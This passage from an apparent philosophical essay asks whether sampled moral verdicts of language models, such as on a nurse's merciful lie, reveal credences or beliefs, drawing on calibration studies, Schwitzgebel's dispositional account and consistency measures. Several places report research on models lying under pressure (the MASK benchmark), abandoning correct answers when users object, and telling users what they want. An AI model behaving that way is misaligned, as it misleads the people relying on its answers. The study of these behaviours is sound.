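for every question $x$ and answer $y$, where the square brackets stand for the groups. Matta and colleagues stress that the two sides differ in kind. The randomness in $g$ comes from the decoder, and the uncertainty in $c$ is about the world. They add that much research on sampling relies on this equation without saying so.

Nobody can observe $c$ directly. But if it is a coherent set of credences, it must obey the laws of probability, and if the assumption also holds, the sampled shares must obey them too. Matta and colleagues tested this on factual questions, mainly with the model Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. They drew 16 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5, which is not the setting Keeling and Street recommend.

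One test used two-step questions, such as "In which city was the director of *Fight Club* born?" (an illustration, not an item from the data). The researchers then supplied the answer to the first step and asked only the second, "In which city was David Fincher born?" They reason that anyone who can answer the full question can answer the easier one, so the model's confidence should never fall, but it fell on 31.0 percent of the questions.

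A coherent agent can fail the same test. Someone might be 90 percent sure that Quentin Tarantino directed *Fight Club* and know that he was born in Knoxville. She would then be about 90 percent confident that the film's director was born in Knoxville. Told that the director was Fincher, she may have little idea where he was born. Her confidence drops because she was misinformed, and she has broken no law of probability. Chance can also produce a fall. If the model's true share were 0.8 on both questions, two sets of 16 samples would show a fall about 41 percent of the time. Matta and colleagues describe the falls as substantial, which chance would not easily explain, but the 31 percent figure alone does not establish that the credences are incoherent.

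Another test is directly relevant to the nurse. The researchers took 1,500 facts, phrased each question in two ways, and compared the model's confidence in its top answer. The average shift was 0.163. They attribute it to sampling each wording independently, and chance could produce much of it. If the true share were 0.5 under both wordings, two sets of 16 samples would differ by about 0.14 on average. Their smaller experiments on nine other models give better evidence that wording has an effect. In those experiments, the spread across several wordings of each fact averaged between 0.25 and 0.68. When they increased the number of samples from 4 to 16 in six models, the spread grew from 0.438 to 0.508, although gaps due to chance should have shrunk.

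Matta and colleagues also checked how well each measure of confidence predicted whether answers were correct. A measure is well calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. They sorted answers into 20 bands by confidence and combined the gaps between confidence and accuracy into one error score, where 0 is perfect. The last column gives the probability that a correct answer has a higher confidence than an incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5.

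| Measure of confidence | Calibration error | Correct answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 16 samples | 0.251 | 0.825 |
| Stated confidence | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Token probability | 0.700 | 0.596 |

The token probability here is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer was correct. Both this measure and stated confidence were close to 1 for nearly every answer, right or wrong. Because they were almost always near 1, rewording the questions changed them by only 0.025 on average, which made them look consistent.

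Sampling therefore gave by far the most informative measure of the three. But calibration does not show that a measure is a credence. As Matta and colleagues point out, a model that is right on 40 percent of questions and always reports 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, although that number gives no information about any particular question. Calibration is also hard to check for moral questions, because cases like the nurse's have no agreed answer.

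### The forced choice

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 that the nurse acted wrongly, must answer "wrong" or "not wrong", and wants to be right. If she always says "wrong", she has a 70 percent chance of being right. If she says "wrong" at random 70 percent of the time, her chance is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent. So a sensible agent with this credence would say "wrong" every time, and would not produce the 70/30 split that was supposed to reveal it.

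Matta and colleagues note that a rational agent who counts all errors equally gives the answer in which she has the highest credence. This is consistent with sampling faithfulness only if a sample is not the agent's choice of an answer. A defender can say that the model supplies the probabilities and the decoder selects the answer. The model is then like an adviser who writes "70 percent" on a slip of paper and hands it to a clerk, who spins a wheel marked in those proportions. Spinning the wheel is a bad way to pick an answer, but anyone who watches enough spins can learn what was on the slip.

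This reply works well for a model that gives its verdict in one token. It works less well for a model that reasons first, because such a model may be close to certain by the time it reaches the verdict. The 0.70 is then the verdict's total probability across all the chains of reasoning the model might have written, and the model never computes that total.

Another possible reply is that the model is not an ideal agent. People asked to guess a long series of random events often divide their guesses roughly in proportion to the odds, although they would be right more often if they always guessed the more likely event. Models might do the same. But this shows only that the credence reading is possible, and there is evidence that strong models behave differently.

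Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a model's degree of belief from its answers to many kinds of question and compared it with the model's decisions at a temperature of 1. The tests covered kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. In weak models, a higher degree of belief made a decision only somewhat more likely. Strong models came closer to following a threshold, deciding one way below a certain degree of belief and the other way above it.

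If strong models treat moral verdicts similarly and the threshold is around 0.5, a credence of 0.7 would produce "wrong" nearly every time. A 70/30 split would then indicate a credence only slightly above the threshold. The model could still have a credence, but the researcher would have misread its size. Smolin and Wilder did not test moral questions, so it is unknown whether verdicts about the nurse follow this pattern.

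### Stated confidence on moral questions

If verdicts are a poor gauge of confidence, a researcher can ask the model how confident it is. A model with a steady credence of 0.7 that an act is wrong should state about 70 percent in every conversation, whichever verdict it then gives. A model that makes up its mind while reasoning might, out of 100 conversations, be 95 percent confident in "wrong" in 70 and 95 percent confident in "not wrong" in the other 30. Its average confidence in "wrong" would be 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.68, which is close to the share of "wrong" verdicts even though the model never stated a figure near it. The researcher would need to look at the individual reports to tell the two models apart, because their averages would be nearly the same.

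Researchers seem not to have made this comparison on moral questions. They have mostly used one measure at a time, and their findings give the credence reading limited support. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) examined 31 answers to versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway vehicle so that it kills fewer people. Every answer included a numerical confidence rating, but some answers never chose an option, and it is hard to see what their ratings expressed confidence in. There was also only one answer per prompt, so the ratings could not be compared with a spread of answers.

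Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured how confident the models' explanations sounded by counting words such as "clearly" and "perhaps". They found that retelling a dispute from another point of view reversed more verdicts than any other kind of edit, yet the explanations sounded more confident. If both the reversals and the tone reflected the model's credence, we might expect more hedging where verdicts were least stable. But the change in tone was tiny, less than one extra confident word per thousand, and a confident style is only a rough substitute for a stated probability.

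Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, gave 32 open models dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, with 1,000 scenarios for each of nine moral contrasts, such as young against old or more lives against fewer. They measured confidence as the squared difference between the token probabilities of the two answers, which in the nurse case would be (0.70 − 0.30)², or 0.16. Confidence varied more from model to model than from contrast to contrast. Most Gemma models were confident whatever the contrast, and Llama models tended not to be. People strongly prefer to save more lives but are much less sure whether to act or do nothing. Most of the models were about equally confident on both.

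A degree of confidence in a moral claim should depend on the claim. Kwon and colleagues' result suggests that these probabilities depend heavily on something more general, such as how decisively a model's training has taught it to answer. Some models may still really be more confident than others in general, as some people are. The models were also choosing whom to save, so their probabilities may reflect preferences rather than confidence that one choice is right.

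Another difficulty is that models seem to give up high-confidence answers more readily on moral questions than on factual ones. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested whether models change their answers under social pressure, such as an appeal to authority or to what most people think. Among answers with an initial confidence above 0.9, its measure of vulnerability was 41.2 percent for moral questions and 19.3 percent for factual ones. This was an exploratory analysis with only six models in the statistical test, and the difference was not significant at the conventional level (p = 0.078). High confidence also does not have to make an answer hard to change, since a person can be 90 percent sure of something on slight evidence and give it up quickly. But if the difference is real, a researcher cannot assume that 0.9 means the same thing in both domains.

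Work on non-moral questions disagrees about how far to trust stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence over 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are correct. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would drop a correct answer when a user objected. The predictions had almost no correlation with what the models did (0.04). Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well.

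Smolin and Wilder's results were more encouraging: in the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers. The two sets of results are compatible because Blandfort and Pawar asked models about themselves, whereas Smolin and Wilder asked about patients, games and experiments. "How likely is it that the nurse acted wrongly?" is a question about the nurse rather than the model, so it may be closer to the kind that strong models answer well.

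Researchers can also check whether a stated probability is the one that drives a model's choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses the principle that, once we know an agent's real credence, its choices should not help us predict the outcome any better. Suppose a model gives several patients the same 30 percent chance of being ill, but its decisions about whom to test still help predict which of them are ill. The model then has information that the stated figure left out. This check works only when researchers can find out the true answer, as they can with a blood test for illness. No comparable test shows whether the nurse acted wrongly.

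### One proposition, two numbers

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, however the proposition is worded. If the question about the nurse and its paraphrase are about the same proposition, a model with one steady credence should answer "wrong" equally often to both, not 70 percent of the time to one and 45 percent to the other. A steady credence can explain why the answers vary within each set of 100 conversations, but not why the share of "wrong" answers differs between the sets.

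If we treat both figures as credences, the model can also be led into a certain loss. Suppose it would pay up to its credence, in pounds, for a ticket worth £1 if a proposition is true. Under the first wording, it pays 70p for a ticket on "wrong". Under the paraphrase, its credence in "not wrong" is 0.55, so it pays 55p for a ticket on that. It has spent £1.25 on two tickets, exactly one of which will pay out, so it loses 25p whatever the truth about the nurse. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book and regard willingness to accept one as a sign of incoherent credences.

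Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much money someone could be sure of making by betting against models' forecasts about stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. The models stated these forecasts as probabilities, so incoherence does not arise only when probabilities are inferred by counting verdicts.

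One reply is that the model has a single degree of confidence, which each wording measures with some noise. People's stated probabilities also shift with the wording of a question, and we do not usually conclude that they have no degree of confidence. Smolin and Wilder treat models' answers this way, and found that differences between equivalent framings largely disappeared in the strongest models. Their framings were instructions about when to act, and it is not yet known whether the same holds for paraphrases of moral questions. Asking a model to reason more may not remove its sensitivity to wording. When Matta and colleagues told a small Llama model to think step by step, its calibration error on factual questions fell by 22 percent, but its sensitivity to paraphrase barely fell, from 0.498 to 0.488.

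If we treat the answers as noisy readings, we can still claim that the model has a credence, but not that we can read it directly from the samples. If the credence is the same under both wordings, at least one of 0.70 and 0.45 is wrong, so sampling faithfulness is false for at least one of the prompts. The obvious remedy is to average over wordings, which gives 0.575 for the nurse. Scherrer and colleagues did much the same in their survey of the moral beliefs encoded in language models.

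Keeling and Street mention that repeated sampling could be extended to several wordings, but say that this would need its own justification. The average across wordings depends on which ones the researcher includes. A third paraphrase that produced "wrong" 90 percent of the time would raise the average from 0.575 to 0.68, while one that produced it 10 percent of the time would lower the average to 0.42, which is below one half and would imply that the model leans against "wrong".

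## The view that there is no belief, or only part of one

If no single figure describes the model's confidence about the nurse, perhaps the model has no opinion about her. This claim is narrower than Pritchard's, which is that generative AI has no beliefs at all. His claim rests on general facts about how these systems work, and it would stand even if the model had condemned the nurse in all 200 conversations. The narrower claim rests on the reversals in the model's answers about her. It denies only that the model believes the nurse acted wrongly, and allows that the same model may believe that Paris is the capital of France.

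Researchers disagree about the general claim. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists, whether language models know things. Among the philosophers, 54 percent said no and 11 percent said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31 percent said no and 34 percent said yes. Most accounts of knowledge require belief, but some respondents may have said no for reasons other than doubting that models have beliefs.

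The narrower claim needs an account of belief that explains why steadiness matters. The dispositional account does this.

### Belief as a pattern of tendencies

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, compares beliefs to personality traits. A hot-tempered person tends to snap at small provocations and to stay angry long after a quarrel. Being hot-tempered is just fitting this pattern, and Schwitzgebel thinks that believing something is also just fitting a pattern. He calls the pattern a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of tendencies people ordinarily associate with a belief.

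His main example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Some of the tendencies are behavioural, such as saying so when asked or offering a beer to a thirsty guest. Others are cognitive, such as concluding that the fridge is not empty. He also includes phenomenal dispositions, which are tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding no beer in the fridge. No single tendency is necessary or sufficient for the belief. The more of them a person has, and the more central they are to the pattern, the more accurate it is to say she has the belief.

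How close a match we require depends on why we are asking. Schwitzgebel imagines a child who has memorised for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were refugees or warriors. If we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, we can say she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620, but in other contexts we might hesitate.

All these tendencies hold only if other things are equal. Joe may know that he has beer but keep quiet because he is stingy, or because a gunman has told him to. Schwitzgebel excuses such lapses, since they arise only in special circumstances and Joe would behave like a believer again once the guest or the gunman had left. But if Joe says he has no beer, and he is not lying, under threat or confused about the question, his answer suggests that he will depart from the pattern in other ways too and counts against his having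 the belief.

### Between believing and not believing

Some people only partly fit the pattern for a belief. Schwitzgebel describes Ellen, who studied Spanish at school and agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly uses words such as "anarquista" as masculine when they refer to a man, and she would withdraw the rule if she thought of one. In another of his examples, Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch with a friend, she sincerely denies that he does, but she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes.

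Schwitzgebel says that Ellen and Geraldine are in between believing and not believing. In his view, even if we knew everything about how Geraldine acts, thinks and feels, it would be inaccurate to say either that she believes her son smokes or that she does not. He distinguishes this from being about 60 percent confident. Someone with that much confidence would be unsure most of the time, whereas Geraldine is quite sure in some situations that her son smokes and quite sure in others that he doesn't.

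On the unsafe-belief view, by contrast, Geraldine's belief would change with the situation, just as the model believes one thing in 70 conversations and the opposite in 30. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is busy with a client's account and not thinking about her son. If her beliefs exist only in the situations that prompt them, there seems to be no answer.

Someone who thinks the model holds the belief might appeal to the "other things equal" clause. The decoder is separate from the network that computes the probabilities, so perhaps the 30 contrary verdicts result from outside interference, like Joe's silence in front of the gunman. But a gunman is a rare circumstance, whereas a decoder picks every word that a chatbot produces. And even at a temperature of zero, which removes the randomness, the two wordings still produce opposite verdicts. The appeal could therefore explain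 the variation within each set of 100 conversations, but not the conflict between the two sets, which looks very like Geraldine's.

Other excuses are better. If a user has asked the model to defend the nurse as a debating exercise, we learn little about what it believes from the answer "not wrong". The same is true if the paraphrase was a different question, because Schwitzgebel accepts misunderstanding a question as an excuse.

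### Accounts that do not require experience

Schwitzgebel's account is hard to apply to a language model because it includes conscious experience, and nobody knows whether models have any. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call accounts like his "wide" and contrast them with "narrow" ones that leave experience out. They give two examples of narrow accounts. Robert Stalnaker (1984) holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Ruth Marcus (1990) holds that a believer is disposed, in the right circumstances and given her desires and needs, to act as if the thing were so, where acting includes speaking.

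A system that feels nothing can be a full believer on a narrow account, but at most a borderline one on Schwitzgebel's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer the narrow account. They argue that if intelligent aliens contacted us, we could know that they had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious.

This dispute matters less for the nurse case than it may seem. If a model has no experiences, the wide account makes all its beliefs borderline, even those about the capital of France. The account therefore cannot explain why the model might believe something about Paris but not about the nurse. That difference has to come from how the model answers and reasons, which matter on both kinds of account.

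### What Schwitzgebel says about language models

In a later paper, Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, applies his account to AI. Superficialism is the view that whether something has a belief depends entirely on surface facts. For Schwitzgebel, these are facts about how it acts, reasons and feels, as opposed to facts about its brain or circuitry. To avoid the question of consciousness, he introduces the term "belief*", with an asterisk, for a state that has everything belief has except the experience. A language model might believe* a proposition if:

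- it consistently affirms the proposition when someone asks about it directly;
- it frequently affirms it when it is relevant to something else the model is writing;
- it rarely denies it, claims not to know, or denies something that plainly follows from it;
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it, together with its other beliefs*, when they matter to what it is writing;
- these tendencies are fairly stable unless the model meets evidence against the proposition.

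Schwitzgebel intends these conditions to be imprecise and says the match need only be good enough for the purpose at hand. Even so, the model matches them poorly in the nurse case. It affirms that she acted wrongly in only 70 of 100 conversations and denies it in the other 30, so its denials are not rare. Its answers also shift when the researcher rewords the question, although a rewording is not evidence about the nurse. The invented figures do not show whether the model meets the second and fourth conditions.

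Schwitzgebel concluded that the language models of March 2025 did not generally meet his conditions. ChatGPT 4.5's answers sometimes favored waffles over eggs and sometimes the reverse. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then reasoned its way to cobalt in the same reply. He thought that models did much better on common knowledge, such as the capital of France, and that the situation was changing fast. Much stronger models have since replaced both. Better training can correct a mistake about the periodic table, but it is less clear that it would settle the questions about breakfast and the nurse, which no reference book answers.

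### Beyond the verdict

All the figures about the nurse come from one kind of behaviour, giving a verdict on request. On a dispositional account, this is one tendency among many. The researcher could test others, each in a new conversation so that no earlier verdict influences the result.

| Tendency | Test | Response that fits the belief that she did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Another nurse asks whether to tell a dying patient a similar lie | Advises against it |
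| Inference | The user adds that staff must report any wrong done to a patient, and asks what follows | Concludes that someone should report this |
| Blame | The user asks whether the son could fairly resent what she said | Says that he has grounds to |
| Conduct in a task | The model sorts a file of cases into good and bad practice for a training course | Puts this case under bad practice |
| Firmness | The user says "I think it was fine" and gives no reason | Keeps to its view |

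None of these tests is decisive. A model might advise against the lie only because the nurse could lose her job. Someone who thinks the nurse did wrong might also think that the son, who abandoned his father, has no right to resent it. On Stalnaker's definition, beliefs lead to action only in combination with desires. A model that has learned above all to give users what they ask for might therefore write the nurse a glowing reference while believing that she did wrong, as a hired writer might.

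Together, the tests can distinguish models whose verdicts split the same way. Suppose two models both split 70 to 30 on the verdict. The first gives the response in the right-hand column about 97 times out of 100 on every other test. Apart from its split verdicts, it fits the stereotype well, and we could reasonably say that it believes the nurse did wrong. The second splits roughly 70 to 30 on every test. It would advise most nurses against the lie and encourage the rest to tell it, and it seems to be a clear case of in-between belief.

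### Whether a 70 percent tendency is a disposition

One might object that the second model is steady, since it will say "wrong" about 70 times in every 100 for as long as anyone keeps asking. Schwitzgebel's definition of a disposition seems to allow for this, because it requires only that something will do, or is likely to do, a certain thing under a certain condition. For example, Carlos is disposed to get angry if his car doesn't start because he is likely to get angry when that happens. The model is likely to say "wrong" under the first wording, so it has a disposition to say it under that wording. Under the paraphrase, it has a slight disposition to say "not wrong". Schwitzgebel adds that having a disposition may be a matter of degree.

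A coin weighted to land heads 70 percent of the time has a steady disposition but no beliefs. A model's tendency to answer "wrong" is evidence of a belief only as part of a wider pattern, and the same tendency could belong to several different patterns.

It could be part of believing that the nurse did wrong. If so, it is a weak version of one of the central tendencies, and the others would have to make up for that.

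Inconsistent answers could also be part of having only modest confidence. Schwitzgebel treats low confidence as a distinct pattern. As people become less confident, they hesitate, qualify what they say, and refuse to commit themselves if a mistake would be serious. A less confident Joe would tell his guest that he needs to check for beer instead of offering one. The researcher can look for this pattern by no longer limiting the model to two replies. If the model now says in nearly every conversation that the nurse was probably wrong, that supports the credence reading. If it confidently condemns her in 70 conversations and confidently defends her in 30, it is more like Geraldine.

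Or the model may believe that the question has no clear answer. A person who believes this may well choose "wrong" more often than not if she has to choose between "wrong" and "not wrong". If she could say "it depends", she would say it every time, and she would tell another nurse that there are good reasons on both sides. A model with these tendencies would have a steady belief about the case, but the forced choice would hide it.

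### Consistency as a test of belief

AI researchers have used consistency as a practical test of belief for some years. In an early example, *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Hase, Kozareva and colleagues trained models further on factual questions and statements, then checked whether their answers were consistent with each other. The models had about 100 million parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Qwen3-235B has more than 2,000 times as many.

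On one set of questions, such as which team a certain player belongs to, the models gave the same answer to two wordings 69.5 percent of the time. On another set, in which they had to complete statements about people, the figure was 25.8 percent. When the models correctly accepted a statement such as "A viper is a vertebrate", they were right 85.6 percent of the time about a statement that followed from it, such as "A viper has a brain". A model that denies that a viper has a brain should also deny that a viper is a vertebrate, but the models did so only 16.5 percent of the time. They therefore probably did little reasoning from one statement to the other when they got the consequences right.

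Hase and colleagues concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. They kept the word "belief" because they thought something can be more or less like a belief, which is close to Schwitzgebel's position. They also found that correct answers were more consistent. On the first set of questions, the answers to the two wordings agreed 91.8 percent of the time when the original answer was right and 61.4 percent when it was wrong. The models may have had something like beliefs about the facts they had learned and guessed at the rest.

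Fierro and colleagues set out a much stricter standard, which they call "belief+". They count a model as believing a proposition $p$, in the ordinary sense, if it gives $p$ high confidence compared with the alternatives. It believes+ $p$ if three conditions hold:

1. it believes $p$;
2. it believes every $q$ that follows from $p$;
3. it believes no $q$ that implies $p$ is false.

They tried this on a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model said that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model failed the third condition.

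Many people would give the same four answers, and few of us would conclude that they do not believe platypuses are mammals. Like Ellen, they have learned a rule without its exceptions. The second condition is even harder to meet, because every proposition has infinitely many consequences and nobody believes them all. Fierro and colleagues also describe a looser, probabilistic standard that considers only relevant consequences, and the model passes that one, since almost no mammals lay eggs. The nurse case involves a more basic conflict, which a forgotten exception does not explain. If the two questions mean the same, the model favours the claim that she acted wrongly under one wording and its denial under the other.

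*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of honesty, makes the most direct use of consistency as a condition for belief. It measures how often models lie under pressure. Lying means saying something one believes to be false, so the researchers first had to establish what each model believed. They asked the model a neutral question three times and, if the question had a yes-or-no answer, added two questions about related details. Another language model identified the answer in each reply. If all the answers agreed, the researchers treated the model as holding the belief. If any two conflicted, or if the model did not know the answer, they recorded "no belief" and did not count anything it said on the matter as a lie.

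There is no partial score, so the result depends partly on luck. Suppose for simplicity that each of the five questions has the same chance of getting the model's more common verdict, and that the replies are independent. The chance that all five replies agree is as follows.

| Share of the more common verdict | Three replies agree | Five replies agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 70% | 37% | 17% |
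| 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% |

The model in the nurse case would pass the five-question check about one time in six. Researchers would credit it with a belief when it passed and record that it had none when it failed, although the model itself had not changed. A model that favours one verdict 90 percent of the time would fail about two times in five. The check works well for answers that hardly ever vary, but it reduces intermediate degrees of consistency to a yes or a no.

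Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass these checks more often, and they take this as support for the idea that models have beliefs researchers can study. If steadiness is part of belief, larger models do come closer to having beliefs about the matters tested. But the benchmark covers only verifiable facts, because its designers left out subjective or widely debated questions. Larger models know more facts, and Hase and colleagues' results suggest that knowing the answer makes replies steadier. The benchmark excludes questions like the nurse case, so its results do not show whether larger models are also steadier on moral questions.

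A model that had only learned to call every lie wrong could also pass, and might still advise another nurse to lie. The two related questions in MASK partly guard against this, but they test far fewer tendencies than Schwitzgebel has in mind.

### Whether a model ought to be consistent

When a person contradicts herself, we usually think something has gone wrong. Schwitzgebel builds this into his account, since he thinks stereotypes reflect how people ought to think as well as how they usually do. If Ellen reasoned it through, she would give up her rule about Spanish nouns. It is less obvious that a language model has failed at anything when it contradicts itself.

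Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that whether a language model has beliefs depends on its training. On their view, a false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are a chef when you are not. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text serve to predict text well, so they are not defective merely because they represent the world falsely. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model has no beliefs and need not be coherent. People write contradictory things, and a model that predicts their writing accurately should reproduce the contradictions.

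Chatbots' further training can change this. If the people who rate a model's answers reward truthfulness, its internal states can acquire the additional function of being true. Hofweber and colleagues think these states may then be beliefs, and that the model ought not to hold contradictory ones, because they cannot all be true.

This makes the reversals hard to interpret, because a chatbot that contradicts itself may lack coherence or may be accurately predicting incoherent text, as it was originally trained to do. Hofweber and colleagues say that nobody can tell which explanation is right for current models, because their training text is too large and too full of contradictions. They propose training new models on partly artificial text in which researchers control the amount of contradiction. In early experiments of this kind, the models' probabilities seemed to follow the degree of incoherence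 in the text.

The nurse case is harder still, because the model may never have acquired the aim of moral truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback rewards what the raters believe to be true. For the capital of France, that is nearly the same as rewarding the truth. But raters probably disagree about merciful lies, and some may prefer a tactful or balanced answer to one that takes a side. If so, the model could have beliefs about geography, and an obligation to keep them coherent, without having any about the nurse. On this argument, consistent answers would not be enough for belief either. A model trained only to predict text would lack a belief about the nurse even if it condemned her every time, whereas on a dispositional account it could have one if its other tendencies fitted that judgment.

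### The objection that a belief can be stored

Many philosophers of mind reject the dispositional account because they are representationalists, who hold that to believe something is to have a representation of it stored in the mind in the right way. On this view, behaviour is evidence of a belief, not what the belief consists in. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, say that Schwitzgebel overlooks the difference between failing to store something and failing to access it. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, make the same point by saying that a belief can be present even if it played no part in producing a particular action.

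Moore and Botterill discuss several of Schwitzgebel's own examples. In one, a man has half forgotten an old friend's name, Konstantin, but can still pick it out from a list. They say the name is still stored but has become harder to recall. In another, Antonio feels sure in church that there is a higher power but does not defend religion in debates. They think he has two contradictory beliefs, and that his surroundings determine which one guides him. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think such contradictions can last because the mind keeps beliefs in separate fragments, which it does not automatically compare. The philosopher David Lewis, for example, reported that he once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that a nearby railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel.

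Both explanations could apply to the nurse. Suppose the model has stored the verdict that she acted wrongly but does not always retrieve it. When it fails, it has to say something, and we can suppose that it picks either reply with equal probability. If it retrieves the verdict in a fraction $a$ of conversations, the share of "wrong" answers is

$$a + \frac{1-a}{2}$$

This equals 0.70 when $a$ is 0.40, so the model would be retrieving its belief in 40 conversations out of 100 and guessing in the other 60. For the paraphrase, the share is 0.45, which would make $a$ −0.10, and $a$ can't be negative. Forty-five out of 100 is close enough to 50 that the difference could be chance, in which case the model never retrieved the belief when given the paraphrase. If "not wrong" really is the more common verdict under the paraphrase, a single stored belief and fair guessing cannot explain the figures.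 The model would need to be like Antonio, with both verdicts stored and the wording affecting which one it retrieves.

These explanations are of little use unless something other than the verdicts can confirm them. Otherwise we could credit the model with any belief it occasionally expressed. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest a test for people, who should judge a stored belief faster than something they have to infer. The test does not carry over easily to language models, because they do about the same amount of computation for each token whether or not the answer is stored. Researchers can look inside a model for a stored verdict, but they would then have to show that it was a belief and not, for example, a record of what people tend to say.

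Schwitzgebel replies that the study of how human minds store information is a science of human beings. An account of belief in general should also cover aliens and future AI systems, he argues, so it should not depend on the details of how human minds are built. He again compares belief with personality. Psychologists might discover the brain mechanism behind extraversion, but an equally outgoing person with a different mechanism would be just as extraverted. He also says that we ask what people believe because we care about what they will do, think and feel, and that we care about the underlying mechanisms only because they support those things.

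Schwitzgebel has another reply that does not depend on his own theory. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he points out that representationalists do not count every stored sentence as a belief. The sentence must also play the right role in reasoning and action, and it may play that role only partly. If a stored verdict about the nurse affected the model's direct answers but never its advice, even a representationalist could call it an in-between case. He thinks talk of "belief boxes" makes representationalism sound more all-or-nothing than it has to be.

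This reply narrows the disagreement but does not end it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum still think that saying a person has two contradictory beliefs is informative, because it describes how the mind produces the mixed behaviour. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all of someone's dispositions, there is nothing left to discover about what she believes. But he does not want psychology to abandon representational theories, and his 2002 paper presents the two approaches as useful for different purposes. A hospital deciding whether to let a chatbot advise its nurses would mainly need to know how the chatbot's answers vary. Engineers who wanted to make the answers more consistent would also need to know whether the model has one stored verdict that it often fails to retrieve, two that compete, or none.

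## How much moral verdicts vary under resampling and rewording

To apply any of the three views to a real model, we need to know how often it reverses its moral verdicts. If a model condemned the nurse in all but one of 10,000 conversations, whatever the wording, there would be little to argue about. The invented figures of 70 and 45 out of 100 describe a far less consistent model. Researchers have been measuring real models since at least 2023, and their results look contradictory. Some found that models nearly always keep their verdict when the prompt changes, while others found that they rarely do.

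### Measuring certainty and consistency

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which changing the prompt changes the verdict. It requires only one answer per prompt, but it is hard to interpret without the noise floor, which is how often the verdict changes when the identical prompt is rerun.

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), proposed measures that use the whole distribution of answers. They start from the "action likelihood", the probability that a model chooses action $a$ in scenario $x$ when the question has the form $z$. Many different replies can express the same choice, so they add up the probabilities of all of them:

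$$p(a \mid z(x)) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p(s \mid z(x))$$

$c(a)$ is the set of replies $s$ that express a choice of $a$. Nobody can list every possible reply, so the researchers sample some, sort them by the choice they express, and use each choice's share of the sample to estimate its likelihood. In the nurse case, "wrong" has a likelihood of 0.70 under the first wording and 0.45 under the paraphrase.

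They measure uncertainty by the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a)$$

With two possible verdicts, entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same one and 1 if it gives each half the time. Entropy is 0.881 for the first wording and 0.993 for the paraphrase, an average of 0.937.

Their third measure, consistency across question forms, compares that average with the entropy of the pooled answers. If $\bar p$ is the average distribution over a set $Z$ of forms, their formula is equivalent to

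$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \Big( H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} H(p_z) \Big)$$

Pooling the two wordings gives "wrong" a share of 0.575, which has an entropy of 0.984. The consistency is therefore 1 − (0.984 − 0.937), or about 0.95.

That score is high for a model whose preferred verdict changed with the wording. The measure depends on how far the probabilities move, whether or not they cross one half. At a temperature near zero, the two wordings would produce opposite verdicts every time, and the same model would score 0.

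### Clear and ambiguous scenarios

Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models 687 scenarios in which one of two actions was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and 680 in which neither was, such as telling a white lie. They presented each scenario in six forms, using three question templates with the two actions in either order. These are changes of protocol, since the scenario stayed the same. They sampled each form at a temperature of 1, 5 times for the clear scenarios and 10 times for the ambiguous ones.

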